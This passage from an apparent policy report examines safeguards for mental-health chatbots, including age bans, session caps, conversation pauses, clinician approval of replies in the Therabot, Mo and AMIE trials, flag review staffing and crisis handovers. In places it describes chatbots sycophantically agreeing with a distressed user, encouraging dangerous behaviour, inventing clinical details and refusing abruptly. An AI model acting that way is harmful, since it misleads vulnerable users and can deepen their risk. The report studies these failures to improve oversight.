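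Child-safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but the announcement also raised questions about how the company would check ages. A strong point in favour of a ban is that, unlike a special version for teenagers, it doesn't depend on the model behaving well in the sixtieth turn of a conversation, which nobody can yet guarantee. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most of that product's safeguards failed in Common Sense Media's tests, and that the group recommends keeping under-18s off ChatGPT.

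There appears to be no published measurement of whether Character.AI's ban reduced harm, or even of how many minors it kept out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the app's young users, describes the age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age, and says that young people still get in, but its evidence on this is anecdotal. According to Infobae, a court filing by a coalition of US states put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, of which over 2.1 million gave an age under 18. The under-18 figure doesn't show how many minors the ban kept out, because a minor may keep an account without access to open-ended chat, and the figure omits minors who lied about their age.

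The ban also ended uses that were harmless or helpful. The same research team analysed 2,236 posts that 13- to 17-year-olds had written on the app's Discord forum before the ban. The researchers report in Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* that 59% of these users had created their own characters. Some wrote long stories with them, and others turned to "comfort bots" for a pep talk before a maths test. People who post on a fan forum are likely to be unusually keen, so the study does not show how common such uses were.

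*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank ITIF, opposes age verification and blanket bans and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. That position would be more convincing if parental controls worked reliably, but Common Sense Media's testers found that new teenage accounts produced no alerts to parents.

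An age check will let some minors through and turn some adults away. Suppose minors write 10,000 of the invented service's 100,000 monthly conversations, and the check recognises 90% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would turn away 9,000 conversations with minors and 4,500 with adults, and let 1,000 with minors through. If 1% of each group is at risk, it would turn away 135 people at risk a month, assuming one conversation each. The refusal page therefore has to show crisis contacts, and adults turned away by mistake need a quick way to correct it.

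An operator that introduces such a limit could also measure its effect by surveying users just under 18 and users who have just turned 18, before and after the change. The two groups differ little except that the limit applies only to the younger one, so comparing their answers would show whether the younger users slept better, felt lonelier or moved to another chatbot.

### Session caps and break reminders

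The best-known limit on conversation length is Microsoft's temporary cap on Bing chats in 2023. A cap makes the user start a new conversation, without the agreement that built up between user and chatbot in the old one, and stops someone from talking to a chatbot all night. It is also easy to enforce, since software can count turns or minutes without assessing anyone's state of mind.

The main weakness of a time limit is that it ignores what the user is saying. Headspace's 30-minute limit would have ended the woman's conversation half an hour before she mentioned her family. She might then have gone to bed, or she might have made the same remark in a new chat, without any context. If the limit had fallen one minute after her remark, it would have cut her off just as she disclosed a risk. The system should therefore delay the limit while a risk flag is active, and carry over a safety note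 if the user returns.

The level of the cap matters too. Character.AI's users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the app, according to the states' filing, as reported by Infobae. If teenagers' use was similar in 2025, the initial two-hour limit would have left many of them unaffected and mainly restricted the heaviest users. Those users could benefit most from a limit, but they are also likely to find it hardest to accept.

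A break reminder is gentler because the user can dismiss it, but that also means it may do little for someone who is manic or deeply attached to the chatbot. An operator can test reminders by showing them in a random half of long sessions and comparing how soon people stop, how often they return within minutes, and how much they use the service after midnight. The operator should exclude conversations flagged for risk, because cheerfully suggesting a break is a poor response to someone who has mentioned suicide.

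### Pausing a conversation and the harm of cutting it off

At Grow, the conversation pauses when a client expresses active suicidal thinking or self-harm. The client sees crisis resources, and the therapist receives an alert and later decides whether to restore access. Pausing stops the model from making things worse and brings in someone who knows the client. Scult and colleagues admit that a client could switch to a general-purpose chatbot. In their experience, clients value the supervised tool, but they give no figures on how many leave.

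Without a therapist to alert, the same pause would leave the user with only a phone number. Morrin compares a hard refusal to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. Psychotherapy that ends early or against the patient's wishes is associated with worse outcomes, though this may be partly because people who are more ill drop out more often. Patients also tend to do better when they and the therapist repair a breach in their relationship. Morrin accepts that the research doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

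Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a chatbot's sudden refusal can feel like rejection, cause shame and discourage the person from seeking help again. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Their main example is an anonymous post on the Chinese platform RedNote, whose author felt deeply understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. One post shows that such distress can occur, but not how often it does or whether it leads to self-harm.

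They propose a staged alternative in which the chatbot explains its limits before any crisis arises. When it detects danger, it acknowledges the user's feelings, explains in plain words which rule applies, and offers two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It tells the user that the limit comes from its design and isn't their fault, then helps with the next step and checks that the plan works for them.

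Nobody has tested the full procedure, and parts of it could backfire. Someone in immediate danger needs the crisis number at once, before several rounds of validation. One sample line tells users they can keep building on their progress when they come back, which could lead a lonely person to rely more on the chatbot. The plain explanation and the choice of next steps seem safest to adopt first.

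A chatbot can refuse a request without ending the conversation. It must never give instructions for self-harm, but after refusing it can ask whether the user is safe. Sword Health's protocol also keeps the chatbot in the conversation after it raises a safety concern. Ending the chat makes more sense when the model itself has started to encourage dangerous behavior. The software should then hand over to a person, or at least show a fixed message that keeps the crisis contacts on screen.

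Ending access to a companion chatbot can distress users even when it is done gradually. Character.AI warned its teenage users, let them download their chats and gave the heaviest users a longer transition of one hour a day, according to Dr. Web's *Teens weinen tagelang um ihre KI-Freunde*, a German summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Some were still distraught, including a 13-year-old who felt she was losing her memories with the characters. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as likely to come from teenagers, and found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent grief or distress. Such reactions show how attached some users were, but not whether those users would have been better off continuing.

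### Releasing, reversing and withdrawing a version

A staged release limits how many people a new fault affects. Before launch, therapists tried out Grow's coach and a group of clients used it in a pilot. Grow now tests each new set of instructions on its benchmarks, then releases it to some clients while others keep the current version.

Small releases reveal common faults much better than rare ones. If the invented service gave a new model 5% of its traffic for a month, the model would have about 50 risky conversations. If 1.9% of them had a serious failure, the upper limit from the earlier test, there would be a 38% chance of seeing none. Splitting the traffic in half would give each version 500 risky conversations. Even if the new version failed twice as often as the old one, the operator would expect about 19 failures from the new version and 9 or 10 from the old, a difference that could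 still be due to chance. A pilot with no failures therefore supports expanding gradually while continuing to monitor for them.

Grow compares versions on safety and quality scores, and on whether clients' language becomes more positive. A sycophantic chatbot could do well on the language measure, since people often feel better when someone agrees with them. An operator should decide in advance that more positive language can't make up for a worse safety score.

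If a new version fails, the operator needs to be able to restore the old one quickly. Reddy and Reddy recommend keeping numbered versions of prompts and policies, and an automatic safe mode that falls back on fixed answers when the system detects violations. Rollback is fast and doesn't require diagnosing the failure, but it also brings back every fault the new version had fixed. Before relying on rollback, an operator that rents its model should check that the supplier still offers the earlier version.

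Withdrawing a chatbot is the surest way to stop it from doing harm, and NEDA did so within a day of the evidence becoming public. But NEDA had already decided to close its helpline, so it had no service to offer instead. An operator should keep the human service running until the chatbot has been shown to work, and should decide beforehand where users will go if it has to shut the chatbot down.

A service can also disappear for financial reasons. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The company warned that it might close if it found no buyer. Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* describes users who feared losing years of conversations, though the company let them request a copy of their data. In December, Character.AI chose a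 newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, to buy the app, subject to a judge's approval.

The sale would include adult users' chat histories but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The states that object to the sale say these chats contain disclosures of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. They also say the contract doesn't require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests after the sale, Infobae reports. An operator that keeps risk notes to protect its users should therefore set a date for deleting them, because a later owner may not have the same purpose.

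## Having a clinician approve each reply

With the adaptations and limits described so far, no person reads the chatbot's reply before the user does. The strictest form of oversight requires a clinician to review each reply first. The software holds the chatbot's draft in a queue. A clinician reads the conversation and the draft, then sends the draft, edits it or writes a different reply. If the user seems to be in danger, the clinician takes over the conversation.

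Having a human in the loop means that a clinician approves each reply before the user sees it, but services that sound as if they work this way often don't. Therabot and Mo, two chatbots known for close supervision, both had staff read replies only after sending them.

### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot, since 2019. They further trained its language model on therapy dialogues curated by experts, then tested the chatbot in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The 210 participants were adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 of them access to Therabot and, for the first four weeks, daily prompts to use it. The other 104 were put on a waiting list.

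Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). However, The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by 6.13 points among users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list, so about 40% of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

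Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a brief from the lab's own centre, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected replies 13 times, such as when Therabot gave medical advice.

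According to the same brief, 95% of the group used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each. If the chatbot replied once to each message, staff read roughly 26,000 replies and corrected about one in 2,000, though they may have missed other errors.

Reading replies only after they are sent means that a correction can come too late. Participants said they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental-health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), so some may have acted on a bad reply before anyone called to correct it. But nobody in distress had to wait for an answer. In high-risk chats, according to Crisis Now, the user can keep talking to Therabot and sees a flashing button that connects to crisis lines and 911, while a member of the care team calls or texts to assess the danger.

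Staff supervised Therabot for everyone who used it in the trial, so the results can't show how safe the chatbot would be alone. The researchers warn that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without clinician oversight. In July 2026 Therabot was still in beta testing, and further trials were finishing or about to start.

### Mo

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service where members ask doctors medical questions. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot that combines several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté et al., 2024) describes three weeks in which a general practitioner (GP) had to rate every message within 15 minutes of Mo sending it. The GP could hide a message, which meant taking over the conversation, or stop Mo at any time. After Mo finished, the GP reviewed the whole exchange and wrote to the patient.

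The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid 3 others, about one in 26 altogether. They judged 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall, although they flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. The GPs were experienced in this kind of chat, but nobody else scored the messages, so a message with an error that a GP missed would have counted as good.

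Mo declined 41% of conversations as out of scope. Some concerned insurance, and others showed signs of mental distress, which Alan's rules require a person to handle. The good record therefore provides no evidence about users like the woman in the earlier example.

Alan's figures do give an idea of how much approval before sending would delay replies. Mo's median response time was 0.2 minutes, compared with 4.8 minutes when a GP answered without Mo. At 4.8 minutes each, the woman would have waited almost two and a half hours for the 30 replies in her conversation. Approving a draft should be faster than writing one, but part of the 4.8 minutes is probably spent waiting for a doctor to become free.

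### AMIE with physician sign-off

Google has tested a design in which a physician must approve some of a chatbot's output before the patient sees it. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash that asks questions but must not give individual medical advice. A second program checks each reply for such advice and can rewrite it up to three times.

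When AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation and drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician sees the transcript, note and message on one screen and can edit the drafts. The physician then authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician approves only one message per case and can do so hours later, so approval doesn't slow the conversation.

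Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give advice. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them. They accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians also rated the finished cases higher when AMIE had done the interview.

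Most of that advantage came from AMIE's drafts. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 scenarios and made them worse in about 13. In 26 of the 60 scenarios, the independent physicians thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately.

Several factors may explain the reviewers' poor results. They had no special training for the task and couldn't question the patient themselves. They may also have edited for purposes, such as billing, that the independent physicians didn't have in mind. When a draft is already good, a change is also more likely to make it worse. The reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up. Still, a service that pays for sign-off would expect it to improve the result, and here it did not do so reliably.

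Reviewing a case also took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could supervise fewer than two AMIE consultations in the time it takes to conduct one. Reviewers also found the work mentally demanding, perhaps because AMIE's notes were long.

### A physician watching live

AMIE's first trial with real patients used even closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. A physician watched every chat through a video call with screen sharing, and had instructions to interrupt if there was a danger of harm or if the patient became very distressed by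 the AI or asked to stop.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They made remarks to three patients, to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The researchers planted no errors, so when a supervisor stayed silent, AMIE may have done well or the supervisor may have missed something.

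The clinic had screened out emergencies and mental-health complaints, but one of the 114 patients who started a chat wanted to discuss a mental-health problem that was not apparent from the stated reason for the appointment. An operator that limits its chatbot to "safe" subjects should expect some users to raise other subjects.

The patient's own clinician was supposed to read the transcript before the appointment. In 16 of 60 surveys, the clinician reported having had no chance to do so, partly because staff had to transfer the transcripts by hand, even though the trial took place at a leading hospital with a research team behind it. If the software had required approval, these appointments would have been late instead of going ahead with the transcript unread, which is safer for some patients and worse for others.

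### Why reviewers miss errors

The AMIE results and a 2025 experiment both suggest that checking an AI's work is harder than it seems. In the experiment, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and clinicians missed some of the errors.

People's attention fades when there is little to find. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s with people who had to watch for rare signals. Scult and colleagues, who argue against universal review, cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. A reviewer who read one reply every 30 seconds would come across a poor message from Mo about every 13 minutes, but would correct a Therabot message only about every 17 hours of reading.

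A better chatbot therefore makes checking replies duller and harder, but users may still be better off. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors when one reply in 26 is bad, but only 30% when one in 2,000 is. Users would receive about 385 bad replies per 100,000 from the worse chatbot and 35 from the better one. The harm comes if the operator believes reviewers still catch 90% and so admits users at higher risk or stops maintaining the detector.

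Reviewers are subject to automation bias as well as fatigue. A reviewer who has approved 500 good drafts has learned that approving is nearly always right, and is likely to read the next one less critically. Vedadi and colleagues' trial couldn't measure how strong this effect is, because the reviewers didn't know which drafts came from a machine. They also reviewed actively, on average seeing a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the sections. An operator can learn little from their 93% acceptance rate alone, since excellent drafts and inattentive reviewers would both produce it.

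A reviewer can also judge each reply correctly on its own and miss what is happening across the conversation. Suppose the woman has complained about her family for fifty turns and the chatbot has sympathised each time. Its next draft says it makes sense that she feels like a burden after everything she has been through. The draft is kind and breaks no rule when read alone, but after fifty turns of agreement it confirms a belief that could lead her to suicide.

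Showing the reviewer the whole conversation would solve this, but it takes time unless the same person reviews every reply. If a new reviewer checks each of the 30 drafts and reads everything from the start, the reviewers together read 465 exchanges instead of 30. At ten seconds per exchange, this takes 78 minutes instead of five. A summary would be quicker to read, but if the chatbot writes it, it may reflect the user's view of her family, just as the replies did.

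### Keeping reviewers alert

An operator can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Staff write conversations in which the draft contains a known mistake, mix them into the queue, and make sure the software can't send them to anyone. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range from about 67% to 89%. Planting errors also gives reviewers more to find. At Therabot's rate of one correction in 2,000 replies, adding one planted error per 100 replies would make errors about 20 times as common, for 1% more work. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, including both slow drift and wrong doses, or the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

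Short shifts can reduce fatigue. If reviewers can concentrate for half an hour, they could alternate half an hour of approvals with other work, such as calling users. The service would need about twice as many trained people, but its payroll would not double if the other work is useful.

The clinician can also judge the case before seeing the draft. AMIE's screen instead shows the transcript and the proposed diagnosis side by side, which makes it easy to interpret the transcript in light of the diagnosis. Writing a full opinion first would use up most of the time the draft saves, but the clinician could answer a single question, such as "Is this person at risk of suicide?", before the draft appears. If the answer conflicts with the draft, the software can prompt the clinician to review the case again.

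A second reviewer would also help. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research showing that having several people read each image improved accuracy but considerably increased the mental load. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% get past both, though more will if the reviewers share the same trust in the chatbot. Vedadi and colleagues also cite evidence that long explanations from an AI can add to the mental load, and that grouping the output into small visual units can reduce it. Shorter notes may therefore help a tired reviewer more than fuller ones.

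Alan made GPs rate each message, which at least forces an action, and trained all of them beforehand. But none of the four trials, including Alan's, compared reviewers with and without any of these measures. For chatbot replies, the case for the measures rests on reasoning and on research in other fields, and an operator should use planted errors to check whether the other measures are working.

### What it would cost

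Reading each of the invented service's conversations once, after it ends, takes the 8,300 hours a month estimated earlier. If each reviewer works 150 hours a month instead of 160, the service needs 56 full-time reviewers rather than 52.

Having a clinician approve each reply before it is sent costs more. The table is based on the assumptions that conversations average ten replies, that a clinician takes one minute to approve each reply, and that 2% of conversations lead to a diagnosis or prescription that takes ten minutes to check.

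| What a clinician reviews | Reviews a month | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every conversation, after it ends | 100,000 | 8,333 | 56 |
| Every reply, before the user sees it | 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 111 |
| Only diagnoses and prescriptions, before the user sees them | 2,000 | 333 | 2 |

At an assumed $60 an hour, approving every reply would cost $1 million a month, or $10 per conversation. That estimate is too low because replies don't arrive at an even pace. A million replies a month averages 23 a minute, so 23 people would have to be on duty day and night with no breaks. If twice as many users write in the evening, the service needs 46 people then, or replies will be delayed at the time of day when many users feel worst.

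By the earlier estimate, up to 19 serious failures a month could occur in the service's risky conversations. If reviewers caught all 19, they would spend almost 900 hours for each one. They would also catch other mistakes, such as wrong medical advice. But even if saving a life justifies any amount of staff time, the 16,667 hours a month would probably be better spent with the 1,000 users at risk than on reviewing drafts about complaints such as sore throats. If the operator could identify those users, each would get more than 16 hours a month with a person.

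Review also delays replies, which can harm the people it is meant to protect. Someone who writes that she wants to die and sees no reply for five minutes may conclude that no help is coming. If an operator holds replies for approval, its software should at least respond to a risk flag immediately with crisis contacts and a fixed message saying that a person is reading the conversation. Therabot's approach, in which the chat continues while someone calls the user, seems better suited to a crisis than holding replies for approval.

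### Decisions that can wait

Reviewing every reply makes the most sense in a trial, when the volume is small and nobody yet knows how often the chatbot fails or in what way. At 30 seconds each, Therabot's 26,000 replies would take about 217 hours to read, less than one full-time job over the study's eight weeks. The team can also use the mistakes that reviewers label to improve the chatbot and test a detector. A small clinic with a few dozen conversations a day could also review every reply.

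In a larger service, approval suits decisions that are hard to undo and don't have to be made within minutes. Prescriptions are the clearest case. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, a virtual clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. The clinic issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review. They also mention ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India and passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Illinois law requires professional review for some uses of AI in therapy, so an operator there may not be free to omit it.

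Checking only diagnoses and prescriptions takes much less clinician time than checking every reply. Two full-time clinicians could do it, as the third row of the table shows, and patients are used to waiting until the afternoon for an antibiotic. Sign-off also makes one named professional accountable for the decision, which a detector can't do.

The software still has to recognise which messages need approval. A user who asks whether she can take two more of her tablets is asking for a dosing decision, even if the chatbot has classified the conversation as being about sleep. AMIE runs a separate check on every reply, which can catch such cases, but the physicians who rated the transcripts still found possible medical advice in 10% of its interviews, although none of it was definite. Three raters who labelled earlier conversations to develop the check agreed only 80% of the time on what counts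 as individual advice. An operator should therefore write down, with examples, which decisions its chatbot may never deliver without approval, and hold a reply when the check is unsure. A reply to someone in danger should never be held for approval.

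## Reviewing flagged conversations and bringing in human help

When the detector flags the woman's remark about her family, the chatbot can keep talking to her without waiting for approval while a person reads the conversation and decides whether she needs help that a chatbot can't give. If she does, the reviewer is responsible for getting it to her. This on-the-loop arrangement takes much less staff time than approving every reply, but it works only if somebody acts on what the reviewer finds.

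### From a flag to a decision

Reviewers can't read every flag at once, so the software has to rank them. If it sorts them by time of arrival, someone who says she will harm herself tonight could wait behind a dozen users who were flagged for figures of speech. The software can instead rank flags by the detector's score and by any mention of a plan or a time. The user's history also helps, since repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag.

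Each urgency rank needs a deadline for review. The operator should track the share of flags that miss their deadline, because the average wait can be 20 minutes even if flags from one Sunday night went unreviewed until morning. Software can page an on-call clinician when an urgent flag is about to miss its deadline. The chatbot should show crisis contacts immediately, whatever the deadline.

Services set different qualifications for reviewers. Grow Therapy uses licensed psychologists and clinical social workers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers trained on the company's policies, with mental-health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fordham University professor Chinmayi Sharma objects that AI companies lack the expertise and professional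 accountability of therapists, who are licensed and trained to assess threats. An operator can partly address this objection by having trained reviewers dismiss obvious false alarms and pass anything doubtful to a clinician.

Reviewers also need to see enough of the conversation. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues in the same article that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. OpenAI gives its reviewers the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. But if the woman's 30 messages average 50 words and the chatbot's 30 replies average 150, the conversation runs to 6,000 words, which takes 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Her messages alone would take about six. The reviewer's screen could first show her messages, the replies near the flag and the dates of any earlier flags, with the rest one click away. It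 has to show some replies so that the reviewer can tell whether the chatbot has been agreeing with her.

The operator should write down what a reviewer may do. For example, a reviewer might be free to dismiss a flag, insert a safety protocol into the chatbot's instructions or send the user a personal message. Alerting a relative might require a clinician's agreement, and calling emergency services might require a second clinician's as well. Without such a list, a reviewer facing an urgent case has to improvise or do nothing.

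Finally, the reviewer records the decision, the reason and the time. This record is most important for dismissals, which leave no other trace. The operator can also give two reviewers the same 50 flags and compare their decisions. If the reviewers disagree on 15, the outcome for a user depends heavily on who is on shift, and the written criteria need revising.

### Three layers at Grow Therapy

Grow Therapy has run such a system for its coaching chatbot. Scult and colleagues report on 352,649 conversations over ten months. That is about 35,000 a month, or roughly a third of the invented service's volume. They divide the safeguards into three layers, starting with the coach's written role and the tests Grow runs before release.

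The next layer is a separate language model that runs alongside the coach during the conversation and screens the client's messages for suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence by a partner and medical emergencies. A lower level of concern leads to a check-in. For example, a client who describes conflict in a relationship may get a question about whether they feel safe at home. A higher level leads to the pause and the alert to the treating therapist, who can read the conversation.

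The last layer reviews conversations afterwards. Another language model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy and safety, and clinicians read a subset, starting with safety events. Grow also samples low-scoring and unusually long conversations at higher rates, which makes sense given the evidence that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It uses a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline.

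Clinicians confirmed a conversation as lower quality about four times as often when the scoring model had flagged it as when it hadn't. Reviewing flagged conversations therefore finds more poor ones than reviewing the same number at random. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captured "a substantial proportion" of the problems, but that phrase could cover a wide range. The fourfold ratio isn't enough to work out how many poor conversations the model missed, because that also depends on the share it flagged, which the paper doesn't give. If the model flagged 10% of conversations, it would catch only 31% of the poor ones, compared with 80% if it flagged half.

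A conversation can also be rated "lower quality" without being dangerous, for example because the coach took the client's side against a friend. The paper reports no miss rate for clients at risk of suicide.

Clinicians were less likely to rate a low-scoring conversation as problematic when the safety model had already intervened in it. Scult and colleagues explain that in many of these cases the intervention had already made the conversation more suitable for the client. That is plausible, but clinicians who could see that the safety model had acted may instead have been more lenient. Asking them to rate the part before the intervention separately would help distinguish between these explanations.

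Three of the paper's authors work for Grow, one advises the company and one collaborates with it on research. The paper doesn't report how many conversations the software paused, how quickly therapists responded or what happened to the clients. Alerts appear in the therapist's online portal, so a therapist might not see one sent at midnight until morning.

### How many reviewers a service needs

The two pairs of error rates applied earlier to the hypothetical service produce very different workloads. The table assumes that each flag takes five minutes to review, that each reviewer works 150 hours a month, and that flags arrive at random at the same rate day and night.

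| | Sensitivity 0.92, specificity 0.85 | Sensitivity 1.00, specificity 0.9916 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags a month | 15,770 | about 1,830 |
| Reading time | about 1,310 hours | about 150 hours |
| Reviewers on duty at any time | 3 | 1 |
| Full-time reviewers employed | 15 | 5 |

Reading the flags would take only nine reviewers in one case and one in the other. The rest are needed to meet the deadline. In the busier case, about 22 flags arrive each hour, and two reviewers reading 12 an hour each could only just keep up. Because flags would bunch by chance, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 21 minutes, with about 8% of flags waiting more than an hour. A third reviewer cuts the average wait to under two minutes.

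In the quieter case, one reviewer has to be on duty day and night but has little to do for most of the shift. The operator pays for about 730 hours of cover a month, and reviewers spend only 150 of them reading flagged conversations. A small service might do better to share night cover with other services or buy it from a crisis organisation.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held in September 2026, when ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, it would amount to 1.8 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take 150,000 hours a week, or about 4,300 full-time reviewers, not counting time spent on false alarms. OpenAI could pay them, but it would have to hire and train a workforce larger than most hospitals have. It is more likely to send reviewers only the most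 serious flags, so how it ranks them would affect users' safety.

### Who takes over

Once a reviewer decides that someone needs help, the operator has several ways to hand the person over.

| Handover | What has to happen | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline number | The user calls or texts | The user does neither |
| Direct transfer | The user accepts and a counsellor is free | The user leaves while waiting |
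| Treating clinician | The clinician reads the alert and makes contact | The alert arrives out of hours, or the user has no clinician |
| Parent | The parent reads the alert and responds well | The parent is part of the problem |
| Trusted Contact | The user has enrolled, the contact has accepted and a reviewer approves the notice | Few of the people at risk may have enrolled |

Giving a hotline number costs almost nothing and keeps the conversation between the user and the crisis line, but it leaves every step to the user, who may be exhausted or ashamed. With a direct transfer, the software opens a chat or call with a counsellor and, if the user agrees, passes on a short summary so that she doesn't have to repeat herself. In August 2025 OpenAI was planning one-click access to emergency services and considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

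A treating clinician knows the person, unlike a hotline worker or a reviewer. The clinician may know that a client often says she can't go on when she means she is tired, or that she never says such things. But many users of a general health service have no treating clinician.

OpenAI introduced alerts in autumn 2025 for parents who link their account to their teenager's. Trained reviewers look at signs of acute distress before OpenAI notifies the parents by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversations and learn only what they need to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI also plans to tell parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

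Alerting a parent could put some teenagers in more danger, as could advising them to confide in one. For example, a teenager may have written about a violent father. An automatic system would send the alert anyway, but a reviewer who has read the conversation can spot the danger. The reviewer needs the authority to withhold the alert and a child-protection contact to call instead.

### Trusted Contact

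Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, lets adult ChatGPT users choose in advance another adult who may be notified if a conversation is flagged. The nominated adult must accept the invitation within a week, and either side can end the arrangement at any time. Before reviewers finish checking the conversation, a message warns the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

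The warning gives the user a chance to speak first, which may be the best outcome available. But it appears before a person has checked the flag, so some users who were never at risk will see it and worry that ChatGPT is about to alarm a family member.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* explains what the nominated person should do after receiving a notice about a user. The notice says only that the user may have talked about suicide in a worrying way. The guidance advises the contact to find a private moment, listen, and ask plainly about suicide, because research shows asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. If the user doesn't answer, the contact should try another route or another trusted person, and should call emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

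The contact has very little information for judging that last point, because a notice about a vague remark looks the same as one about a plan for tonight. An operator could let users decide at enrolment whether the notice may include a level of urgency. That would reveal slightly more, but it could spare a contact who can't reach the user at 2 a.m. from guessing.

Enrolment limits the feature more than its design does. If 10% of the hypothetical service's 1,000 at-risk users had enrolled, the detector caught 92% of them and reviewers approved 90% of those cases, the service would send about 83 notices a month about these users. The people who enrol are probably also those who have someone to nominate and were well enough to plan ahead. A woman who thinks her family would manage better without her might not want to burden anyone with the role.

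### Whether help arrives

A handover can fail at any step after the reviewer's decision. The user has to follow the referral or the contact has to respond, and the conversation that follows has to help. Neither OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact nor Grow's paper gives figures for any of these steps.

Related evidence makes a benefit plausible. OpenAI quotes Arthur Evans of the APA as saying that social connection consistently protects people in distress. In the crisis-line research that Morrin cites, callers often improved during supported contact. But a friend who gets an unexpected notice from a technology company may respond clumsily. People who have already reached a counsellor may also differ from those who see a helpline number and close the window.

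An operator can measure the early steps itself. For example, it could show every flagged user the crisis number and give a random half a button that also opens a chat with a counsellor. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other reach a counsellor, the operator would need about 680 people at risk in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 920 such people flagged a month, that takes about six weeks. The crisis service can count connections from each version without identifying anyone. Connections are a better measure than clicks because a person can tap the button and hang up.

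It is harder to find out whether people were safer afterwards. If the operator messaged users the next day to ask how they were doing, mainly those who felt well enough would reply. An operator with a partner clinic could compare later emergency visits, with users' consent, but these visits are rare enough that a single service might need years to collect enough data. When a service alerts a user's contact, the operator could at least ask both people a week later whether they talked and whether it helped.

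### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town, killed eight people at home and at a secondary school and then took her own life, DW reports. OpenAI's abuse detection had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided the activity didn't meet its threshold, and banned the account.

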